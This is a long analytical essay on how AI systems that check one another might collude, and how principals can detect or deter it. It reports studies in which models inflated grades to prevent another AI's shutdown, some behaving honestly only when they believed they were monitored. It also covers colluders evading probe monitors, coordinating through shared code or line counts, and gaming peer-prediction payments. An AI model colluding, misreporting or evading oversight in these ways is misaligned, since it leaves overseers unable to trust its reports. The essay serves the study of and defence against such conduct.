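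To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction, told them that they could choose whether to go along, and trained a probe on the difference between those who joined and those who refused. Without the instruction in view, this decision probe scored 0.73. The committee results show how much each detector would catch before the vote if the principal tolerated false alarms in 1 per cent of innocent discussions:

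| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the wrong option | 0% |
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Better of two AI judges reading the discussion | 25% |
| Decision probe | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

Monitors that read only the discussion did poorly partly because, in 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote.

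The decision probe would help a principal only modestly. In the earlier calculation, a 5 per cent chance of collusion limited the likelihood ratio of unanimous approval to 20. If the probe performed as it did in the committees and raised no alarm, the chance of collusion would fall to about 2.8 per cent and the limit would rise to about 35.

The probe that responds to instructions is still useful when the principal cannot see them, for example after an intruder has inserted one into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to collude without instructions. The instruction probe flagged every discussion that included these agents, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the honest discussions. In the same test, the decision probe flagged none of the honest discussions and 14 per cent of those that included colluding agents.

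Colluders can also adapt. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts that the stronger probe caught fell from 87 to 55 per cent, although resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade a probe. Their probe did no better than chance on another team's examples of collusion that had emerged without instructions. A simple word count did well on those examples because the agents had discussed their collusion openly.

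A collusion detector is itself a verifier, so the principal needs a reason to trust it. If the detector is another AI model, it may share the reviewers' blind spots or collude with them. A probe is too simple to collude, but using one requires access to the models' activations, which companies that rent AI models over the internet usually lack. The probe's accuracy figures come from discussions in which researchers planted the collusion and so knew the right answer. Those figures are a good reason to trust the probe only if real collusion resembles the planted collusion.

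## Whether capable AI systems would collude anyway

Verifiers that cannot exchange messages can still collude if each can predict what the others will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects AI systems much more intelligent than people to collude this way whatever their designers do. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent it. If Yudkowsky is right, a principal gains little by having highly capable systems check one another.

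### The case for inevitable collusion

Yudkowsky put his argument to Drexler in an online exchange in 2022. Suppose that people oversee 20 AI systems far more intelligent than themselves and reward any system that exposes another's misconduct. Yudkowsky assumes that all 20 would do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, and that they can predict one another well enough to cooperate conditionally. Each could simulate the systems it might be dealing with and join in if it expected enough cooperation in return. He also argues that blocking the strategies the designers can think of is not enough, because they cannot foresee every strategy open to systems more intelligent than they are.

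AI systems could collude without liking one another or wanting the same things. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares human overseers to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. A system's incentive to inform rather than collude therefore depends on both the reward and how much the systems could seize for themselves.

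The assumption about prediction is more contentious. *A Common-Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* defends it by arguing that in any situation some action best serves a system's goals, and better reasoners find that action more often. Highly capable systems should therefore reason alike, and each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. They could then coordinate without communicating, just as two suspects who knew each other well enough could give the same alibi in separate rooms without having agreed on one.

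But two systems could agree about every fact and still want different things, and there are many ways to divide the gains from collusion. Each system must also treat its own choice as evidence of what similar systems will choose, and cooperate for that reason. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality and thought that knowing the others think similarly was enough to justify it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls that claim controversial, "to say the least".

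*A Common-Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* also makes a simpler argument. Two rival colonial powers may hate each other far more than they dislike a local tribe that tries to play them off against each other. But they meet more often and understand each other better, so each hears of the tribe's offers and can outbid them. AI systems that negotiate faster with one another than with people would have the same advantage. Isolating the systems would weaken this argument, because it depends on them communicating.

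### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have shown how self-interested systems could trust each other even if they meet only once. Suppose that reviewers A and B both know a program is flawed. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A informs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each reviewer gets a higher payoff by informing, whatever the other does. If they choose separately and care only about their own payoffs, both will inform and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a principal who wants verifiers to expose one another would want to put them in one.

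Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit computer programs to choose for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose A and B submit the same program, which stays silent if the other program is identical to it and informs otherwise. The texts match, so both stay silent and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program detects the difference and informs, which leaves B with at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz called the pair a *program equilibrium*.

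Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. A group can sustain any outcome that gives each member at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs follow the agreed plan if all their texts match, and otherwise they punish the member whose text differs. A principal can therefore break the equilibrium by guaranteeing that an informer gets more than it would from colluding, whatever the other members do. Here that means a payoff of more than 3, even when both reviewers inform.

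Cooperation that depends on an exact match is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, would stop the two programs from cooperating. A program could instead simulate the other to see what it will do, but if the other does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

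Barasz and colleagues avoided both problems with a program called FairBot. It stays silent if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will stay silent too, and otherwise it informs. Two FairBots will both stay silent because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem covers formal systems that can express arithmetic and prove facts about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can prove the statement itself.

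If it is provable that both FairBots stay silent, each will find a proof that the other stays silent, so both will stay silent. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both stay silent, so each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and stays silent.

FairBot never stays silent while the other program informs on it, provided the formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would inform on a program that always informs. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it informs on any program that always stays silent.

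A small change in design can reverse the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that stays silent unless it can prove that the other will inform. It seems more trusting than FairBot, but two copies that can search through long enough proofs will inform on each other. If "both inform" is provable, each copy finds the proof and informs, so this time Löb's theorem guarantees that both inform. Intelligent systems that read each other's code will therefore not always cooperate.

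These results also require each program to see the other's real code, and that code must determine what the other does. Each program must also be able to find the proofs. Critch and colleagues' example programs do this by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order up to a set length. Barasz and colleagues say that all their programs have versions with limited computing power, but Critch and colleagues are unsure that existing logic is adequate for all of them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers what the model will report about a payments program.

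Good predictions might be enough for collusion, even without proofs. Suppose B stays silent when it predicts that A will and informs otherwise, and that its predictions are right with probability *p*. A can expect 3*p* from staying silent and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from informing, so A does better by staying silent if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the principal raises a lone informer's payoff from 5 to 20, *p* must be above 91 per cent. A larger reward therefore helps deter collusion, but less so as the verifiers get better at predicting one another.

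Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict cooperation from code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and for 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

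That model is now well behind the best, but the task was also much easier than predicting another language model. People had written the programs for a simple game, and a principal could read them too. In a second experiment, AI agents wrote their own programs after seeing their opponents' previous ones. Agents told to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. Readable code can therefore help honest parties as well as colluders, but a principal loses that benefit if verifiers can interpret one another's workings and people cannot.

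### Drexler's reply

Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. He made the case in a 2019 report, reposted it in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it:

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
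| Resemblance | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few restricted channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared |

Collusion is easier when systems make repeated decisions together, because they can punish an informer the next time. Withholding information about the situation makes collusion harder, because a system can hardly predict what others will do if it doesn't know what they are or what they have been asked to do.

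According to Drexler, good engineering already favours the conditions that hinder collusion. Developers get better answers if several different systems make proposals and others look for faults. They can limit which systems communicate, give each one only the information its task requires, and apply a fixed model to each problem without memory of earlier problems. He also thinks that a system intelligent enough to infer that other systems exist would infer that some are critics and competitors and that collusion is risky.

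Drexler claims only that some design can prevent collusion. One such design is enough to refute the view that capable systems will always collude, even if other designs fail. Yudkowsky conceded that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems includes one that would turn on the others. He doubted that current training methods could produce a useful set like this, and noted that a system that betrays the others does not necessarily help people.

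Drexler is right about the logic, but a principal needs to know that its own design is one that works. Colluding verifiers would act as if it did, so the principal cannot learn this from their reports.

### How much one defector matters

Drexler's case depends heavily on collusion failing when a single member defects. Suppose that 20 verifiers each stay silent about a flaw with probability 0.95. All 20 stay silent only 36 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but 95 per cent of the time if they are copies that always decide alike. If they are four groups of five copies, they make only four independent decisions, and all 20 stay silent 81 per cent of the time.

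This protection disappears if the principal takes a majority vote. With 20 independent verifiers, at least 11 will almost certainly stay silent, and the few who object will be outvoted. One critic of Drexler made a similar point about politics, arguing that rulers often purge their inner circles to keep them small because a rebel needs a critical mass of supporters, which is harder to prevent in a large circle. To benefit from having many verifiers, the principal must therefore be ready to act on a lone objection and have some way to tell whether it is true.

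Members of a larger group are also less willing to collude. Suppose successful collusion is worth 3 to each member, silence is worth nothing if anyone informs, and informing is always worth 1. With one partner, a verifier does better by staying silent if it thinks the partner is more than 1 in 3 likely to do the same. With 19 independent partners, it needs to think each is at least about 94 per cent likely to stay silent, so even a small doubt about each partner can make informing the better choice.

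Better prediction could remove those doubts. If the probability that each member stays silent rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that all 20 do so rises from 36 to 82 per cent. Yudkowsky in effect expects capable systems to reach such confidence, while Drexler expects designers to keep them from getting the information they would need. Experiments on current models cannot settle how systems far more capable than people would behave.

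David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He accepts Drexler's argument that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires a large ensemble and careful design. In an unconstrained game with two players, such as a debate between two AI systems, he agrees with Yudkowsky that the chance of collusion probably approaches 1 as the systems become superintelligent. Arithmetic supports his distinction between large ensembles and pairs, since two independent verifiers that each have a 0.95 chance of staying silent would both do so about 90 per cent of the time. Dalrymple also uses algorithms in which a bad suggestion from an AI system can slow the search for an answer but cannot make the answer wrong.

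Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagree about how capable the checkers need to be. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how these would protect anyone from the stronger systems that would soon follow. Drexler replied that systems confined to limited tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and testing defences, and so help people prepare. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that a monitor must be clever enough to detect deception by the systems it watches, but not so clever that it becomes a threat itself. It may be possible to meet both conditions when the task is checking a payments program, but perhaps not when it is checking a plan that no person can follow.

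### Copies, the internet and shared training

Readers of Drexler's 2022 post doubted that designers could meet the conditions he listed. The most obvious difficulty was that a copy of a model may have no reason to betray another copy if it reasons that both will make the same choice. The critics knew of no reliable way to train this reasoning out of a model. Copies that knew they were copies would also pass Tennenholtz's test for identical programs without reading any code.

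Drexler agreed that copies might support one another's deceptions and said that for some purposes a principal should count them as a single source of information. But he thought restrictions could still limit what copies do, since they cannot coordinate on new information without a channel to share it or synchronise their actions without a common clock. A principal can also save a copy's state, run it again with different inputs and compare the answers, which makes some lies risky. Above all, Drexler expected designers to use different models for different roles, such as proposing a plan and criticising it.

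Another objection was that developers will deploy models on the internet, where the profits are, and cannot restrict communication there. Drexler answered that this shows only that some systems have poor security, and that it defeats only one of his six obstacles. Isolation has since failed even in a developer's own tests, at OpenAI in July 2026. The obstacles are also less separate than his answer suggests, because systems that find a way to communicate can use it to learn what the others are and what they are doing. That removes a second obstacle, their ignorance of the situation.

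The critics also pointed out that language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Drexler again replied that this weakens only one obstacle. The objection is stronger now than it was in 2022, because there is evidence that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. But models that make similar mistakes do not necessarily have similar aims, and one might still report the other if it is rewarded for finding the other's faults.

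### How current models grade one another

Models can undermine mutual checking just by being too lenient with one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that AI models sometimes inflate another model's grade when a low grade would lead to that model's shutdown.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, reports tests of eight models on two grading tasks. In one, a model acting as critic summarised a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so under the company's guidelines the right grade was C, which would trigger the shutdown of another AI agent. In the other, the critic marked 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and the researchers had chosen answers that deserved to fail. The researchers could recognise a false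 grade because they knew the correct result in advance in both tasks.

The researchers also varied the critic's history with the agent. Records described the agent as a cooperative partner (with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), a mixed one (5.2) or an uncooperative one (2.1). The critic found this history in a company file or in a summary of its own memory, and in some versions its instructions also mentioned the history. Song told Fortune that the prompt did not mention preserving the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Fortune also reports that in some cases the critic appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and alter the scores when it thought they were not.

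The replication tested five of the eight models on the behaviours where the original study had found significant effects, including false grading. It found that critics favoured the other agent whatever their history, and more strongly when the history was good. The trend matched the original's direction for most tasks. Across all the behaviours tested, the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini with the same set-up. The replication therefore claims to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

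Both teams used GPT-4.1 mini, another AI model, to extract the critics' scores from the transcripts. Extracting scores is simpler than judging the work, and the replication team checked a random sample of 50 transcripts by hand.

The inflated grades do not show that models feel loyalty to one another. Potter said that her team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation", according to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) reports that the researchers consider it more likely that models absorbed human patterns of loyalty from their training text, or that they extended a rule against causing harm to shutting down a working AI system. Some critics suspect that the models recognised that the test was artificial and responded to its setup.

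The replication also tested whether the models were lenient only toward AI agents. It replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score and kept everything else the same. In the four models tested, the results for people and AI agents did not differ significantly. This suggests that the models are reluctant to cause serious consequences for any colleague, human or AI, and it counts against a special alliance among AI systems.

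In the Qwen3.5 family, the tendency to protect the agent generally declined as model size increased, though unevenly. The measure combined false grading with other ways of protecting the agent. The replication suggests that larger models may apply their safety training more consistently, but also that they may be better at noticing a test, which would make the decline less reassuring.

A critic can inflate a grade out of leniency, without colluding or expecting anything in return. If reviewers A, B and C each know that a bad report would shut a colleague down, leniency alone could produce all six of their certificates. Hiding the consequences and the reviewers' shared history should make false grades less likely, because the inflation increased with the quality of that history. This is a modest use of Drexler's advice to withhold knowledge of the situation and requires no theory of what a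 superintelligent system would do.

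## Paying verifiers for agreeing with each other

A verifier that goes easy on colleagues, or approves programs without reading them, might do better work if the principal paid for accuracy. But the principal seems to need to know which reports are accurate to do this, in which case it would have little need for verifiers. *Peer prediction* avoids this problem by paying each verifier according to how its report relates to the reports of others.

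The simplest version pays a verifier 1 when its report matches another verifier's report on the same item, and nothing otherwise. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this output agreement. Suppose that 90 per cent of programs are sound and that each verifier is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two honest verifiers are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of programs, so each earns an average of 0.82 per program. Two verifiers that always report "sound" each earn 1 per program without checking any.

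Paying for matches can also tempt a verifier to misreport even when it has done the work and its peers are honest. In this example, false alarms are as common as true ones, so a flaw that a verifier finds is real only half the time. The verifier therefore expects an honest peer to say "sound" half the time, and it earns no more by reporting the flaw than by hiding it. If 95 per cent of programs were sound, it would expect the peer to say "sound" 64 per cent of the time and would earn more by hiding the flaw.

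### Paying for forecasts

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a payment scheme that removes a verifier's incentive to hide a flaw when the other verifiers are honest. The scheme turns each verifier's report into a forecast of what another verifier will say, and pays for the forecast's accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

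In the example, a verifier that finds a program sound should think it 89 per cent likely that a peer will also say "sound". One that finds a flaw should think it 50 per cent likely. The principal therefore treats each report as a forecast of the chance that the peer says "sound", with "sound" meaning 89 per cent and "unsound" meaning 50 per cent. Under one proper scoring rule, the principal pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A verifier that says "sound" then receives 0.99 if the peer also says "sound" and 0.21 if it doesn't, while a verifier that says "unsound" receives 0.75 either way. A verifier that has found a flaw therefore expects 0.75 for reporting it and 0.60 for hiding it.

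Honesty is now a Nash equilibrium, since no verifier can gain by lying while the others tell the truth. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Miller and colleagues with the first scheme to make honesty strictly the best reply without checking any report. But the scheme has other equilibria, including one where all verifiers always say "sound" and earn 0.99 each, more than the 0.87 that honest verifiers earn on average. To calculate the forecasts, the principal must also know in advance how common flaws are and how accurate the verifiers are.

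In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) had respondents supply the forecasts themselves. Each gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be among the others. The method gives high scores to answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". On a flawed program, 90 per cent of a large honest panel would say "unsound", but the panel's average prediction would be only 46 per cent, because the members that missed the flaw would expect few objections. On a sound program, 10 per cent would say "unsound", below the average prediction of 15 per cent. The correct answer is more common than predicted in both cases. According to Prelec, truthful answers maximise the expected score even for respondents who believe they are in a minority, as a verifier that finds a rare flaw often will.

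Honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium under Prelec's method, but the guarantee requires the number of respondents per question to grow without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that so many respondents are impractical when each report takes money or effort. They add that a later version for small groups lacks this guarantee, because verifiers earn the maximum payment if they all give one fixed answer.

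### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution relies on verifiers usually judging many items. It pays two verifiers for matching on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their reports match on different items. Honest verifiers in the example say "sound" 82 per cent of the time, so their reports on two different programs match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or 0.705. Their reports on the same program also match 82 per cent of the time, so each earns 0.82 − 0.705, or 0.115, on average. Verifiers that always say "sound" match every time on both the same program and different ones, so they earn 1 − 1, or 0. Verifiers that decide by tossing a coin, weighted or not, also earn 0 on average.

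In general, if a share *s* of items is sound and each verifier is right with probability *p*, honest verifiers earn 2(2*p* − 1)²*s*(1 − *s*) units per item. The principal can scale this up to cover the cost of careful work. If checking a program costs a verifier 1 dollar, each unit in the example must be worth at least 8.70 dollars. Verifiers earn fewer units as flaws become rare, so if 99 per cent of programs were sound, each unit would have to be worth about 79 dollars.

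Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium if verifiers who make an effort are right more than half the time and the scheme assigns items and partners suitably. They also proved that no other equilibrium pays any verifier more, as long as verifiers treat all items alike before examining them. Verifiers earn the same in an equilibrium where everyone works hard and then reports the opposite of what they found, but Dasgupta and Ghosh considered this equilibrium unnatural and risky.

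These proofs cover only questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same payment can fail when there are more. If two graders mark essays from one to five, a one from the first makes both a one and a two from the second more likely. The graders can then earn more by agreeing to give a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. The payment is safe if each answer from one grader makes every different answer from the other less likely. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 104 grading questions from online courses, and it held for about a third of those with three possible grades and none of those with more.

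Their solution, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The principal needs to know which pairs of answers do so, but can estimate this from the reports if there are enough items. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no strategies pay more than honesty, and that any pair of strategies in which at least one verifier ignores the evidence pays strictly less. Other strategies that use the evidence may pay the same as honesty. They also showed that for some kinds of items, no scheme of this type can rule out such ties.

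### What the theorems leave out

Suppose the two verifiers agree to say "sound" if a program has an odd number of lines and "unsound" if it has an even number. Their reports on the same program always match. About half of all programs have an odd number of lines, so their reports on different programs match half the time. Each verifier therefore earns 0.5, more than four times what honest verifiers earn.

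| What both verifiers do | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, with independent mistakes | 0.82 | 0.705 | 0.115 |
| Report honestly and never make mistakes | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Always say "sound" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report honestly, with identical mistakes | 1 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| Report whether the number of lines is odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

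The scheme rewards verifiers for any information about the item that they have in common, whether or not the principal wants it. Two copies of a model that are right 90 per cent of the time and make all the same mistakes earn 0.295, while two verifiers that never make a mistake earn 0.18. The shared mistakes raise the copies' pay because each copy's report also predicts the other's mistakes.

The line-counting strategy is consistent with the theorems because their assumptions exclude it. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a verifier can either study an item and base its report on its judgement, or make a report unrelated to the item. It cannot base its report on some other feature of the item. They also assume that verifiers cannot collude because they do not know whom the scheme will pair them with. Shnayder and colleagues give each verifier the items in a different random order. This prevents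 a pair from agreeing to say "sound" on every second item, but they can still coordinate by counting the lines in each program, since shuffling does not change that number.

Shnayder and colleagues call the problem seemingly pervasive. They note that people labelling images could report the colour of the top-left pixel or the number of kittens. They show that verifiers have no reason to switch to another feature if reporting the intended information pays more than any alternative could. In the example, that condition fails if both verifiers can see another feature perfectly and it occurs in about 6 to 94 per cent of programs.

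The theorems also assume that verifiers care only about their payments. This excludes Shnayder and colleagues' example of a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business, as well as the colluders a principal has most reason to fear. Suppose two reviewers judge every program honestly except the flawed payments program, which they have agreed to approve. They are certain to match on that program, while their reports on different programs match at the honest rate of 0.705. The scheme pays each of them 0.295 for the false approval, more than twice what honest reviewers average.

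### When peer prediction makes spot checks worse

A principal that can check a few items itself might use those checks to keep verifiers honest under peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that even a tiny chance of being paired with a trusted verifier stops blind approval from being an equilibrium. Blind approval earns nothing, so the rare chance to match a trusted verifier gives every verifier a reason to work. Dasgupta and Ghosh also argued that relying on random checks alone would waste a great deal of effort.

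In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by giving verifiers a second source of information. Each verifier can either study an item, which takes effort, or glance at an irrelevant feature that everyone sees the same way. For example, a student grading essays might look only at their length or formatting.

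They first considered schemes that use no checks, work for any group of at least three verifiers, and need no advance knowledge of how reports are distributed. They proved that for every such scheme, there are situations in which all the verifiers would be better off reporting the easily observed feature. The scheme bases payments only on the reports, which don't show which information the principal wanted. If careful judgements and the easily observed feature produce the same pattern of reports, verifiers earn the same payments either way, but reporting the feature takes less effort.

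Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using spot checks. Both pay for agreement with a trusted report on the items the principal checks. On the remaining items, one uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount whatever the verifier reports. They proved that, under natural conditions, fixed payments need no more checks than peer prediction. The result covers every scheme of this general kind that they knew of, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues.

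Fixed payments also give a stronger guarantee than peer prediction. With enough checks, they make honesty each verifier's best choice whatever the others do. Peer prediction needs at least as many checks just to make honesty the equilibrium that pays everyone best.

In the running example, suppose that the principal's own checks are always right and that it pays verifiers for matching them in the same way, subtracting matches on different items. An honest verifier then earns 0.144 on average for a checked program, and one that reports whether the number of lines is odd earns nothing. Suppose also that examining a program costs a verifier 0.0144. If the principal pays a fixed amount for each unchecked program, honesty is worthwhile once it checks more than 10 per cent of programs. If it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments for unchecked programs instead, it must check about 76 per cent before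 honest verifiers earn more than line-counters, because those payments give line-counters 0.5 for each unchecked program.

If verifiers have no easily observed feature to coordinate on, Dasgupta and Ghosh's result still holds and a few checks are enough. Gao and colleagues argue that such features are nearly always available, since even an item's name or description could serve. It is less clear whether people would use them to coordinate. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people paid through peer prediction reported truthfully, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

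Gao and colleagues also assume that the principal doesn't mind how large the rewards are, as when they are grades or points, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports. They suggest that checking more often when reports look suspicious might catch collusion more efficiently. They also describe a scheme that arranges students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and peer prediction determines the rewards for each lower layer. If the checks keep the top layer honest, honesty is also the best choice for each layer below in turn, so it is the only equilibrium. The scheme works only if every student knows which layer they are in.

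### Payments that resist coalitions

Another approach is to design payments that resist collusion. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, studies payments for online feedback, where colluding buyers can all submit the same report. Shnayder and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with one item, two verifiers and two possible answers, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

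More peers give the principal more options, and Shnayder and colleagues credit Jurca and Faltings with a design that uses three. In the running example, suppose four verifiers judge each program and the principal compares each verifier's answer with the other three. The principal pays 1 for saying "sound" if exactly two of the other three say "sound", and 2 for saying "unsound" if exactly one of them says "sound". Honesty is each verifier's best choice if the others are honest, and it earns about 0.25 on average. If all four always give the same answer, they earn nothing.

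Colluders can get round this rule by staging a disagreement. If one says "sound" and the other three say "unsound", whatever they find, the three earn 2 each and the group averages 1.5 per verifier. None of them could earn more by changing its answer alone, and they can take turns giving the lone "sound" answer. Gao and colleagues likewise describe Jurca and Faltings's payments as penalising or eliminating *symmetric* uninformative equilibria, in which everyone follows the same strategy. These payments also depend on knowing in advance how common flaws are.

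Isolating the verifiers would make it harder for them to stage a disagreement, because they must first agree on who says what. It would do less to prevent line-counting, since each verifier can follow the same rule without knowing who the others are.

### Training and testing language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant A's answer, first without seeing participant B's answer and then after reading it. B's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If reading B's answer makes A's answer ten times as likely in the expert's estimate, B scores log 10. The principal does not need to know the right answer.

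The idea is that a participant that understands a problem can help the expert predict even others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts with a representative range of beliefs.

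Qiu and colleagues tested the method in training on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

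Peer prediction was best at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, but a weak one has to rely on a witness, so an honest witness helps more and a deceptive one does more damage.

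The correlation between a category's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 across categories in science, technology and mathematics, but 0.33 across the others. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The tests of whether better models score higher included a model with 405 billion parameters, but the participants in the tests of deception had at most 27 billion.

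Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion. In their model, a deceptive participant starts from its honest answer and changes it by some rule, so the proof does not apply to participants that coordinate on something else. For example, participants could agree to include the same unusual phrase in every answer to a given question. An expert that didn't know about the agreement would find each answer much easier to predict after reading another, so it would give them all high scores.

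They did vary the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results with three were mixed. The deceptive participants were told to deceive, but they were not trying to raise one another's scores. Models that learned to raise one another's scores could be considerably harder to detect.

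The method also relies on the expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that the expert need not be honest, because the scheme can reward it for accurate probabilities. But they did not use that reward in their experiments, partly because evidence suggests that weak models tend not to be deceptive. To choose an expert, they recommend trying several models on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best.

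## Testing verifiers on cases with known answers

Peer prediction can reward verifiers for agreeing on the wrong answer because nobody in the scheme knows the right one. A principal that knows the answers to a few cases can reward accuracy directly. In a *known-answer test*, the principal gives a verifier one of these cases without revealing that it is a test. The company in the payments case could put flaws into some sound programs and mix those programs with the real work. If a reviewer approves one of them, the company can conclude that the reviewer is careless or dishonest without relying on another reviewer.

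### When honesty pays

Suppose a reviewer gains *b* each time it passes a program with a real flaw and loses *L* each time it passes one with a planted flaw. A share *q* of the unsound programs it sees are planted. When it finds a flaw, it doesn't know which kind it has found. Honesty pays if the expected loss from hiding the flaw exceeds the expected gain:

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*b*

If *b* is 1 and *L* is 20, *q*, the planted share of unsound programs, must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If 1,000 of 10,000 programs have real flaws, the company needs to plant at least 51 more flawed programs. If only 100 have real flaws, it needs to plant at least six.

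The condition has to hold for every kind of case that the reviewer can tell apart. Planting flaws in spreadsheets does not deter a reviewer that lies only about payments programs. The required *q* also rises with the reviewer's gain from lying. If getting one program accepted is worth 1,000 to the reviewer and the penalty is still 20, *q* must exceed 98 per cent.

Planted cases must also look like real ones, and verifiers must be isolated during these tests too, so that they cannot tell one another which cases are planted. Suppose the company makes a test by altering a real program and sends the original to reviewer A and the altered copy to reviewer B. If A and B can compare the two, they will spot the alteration at once.

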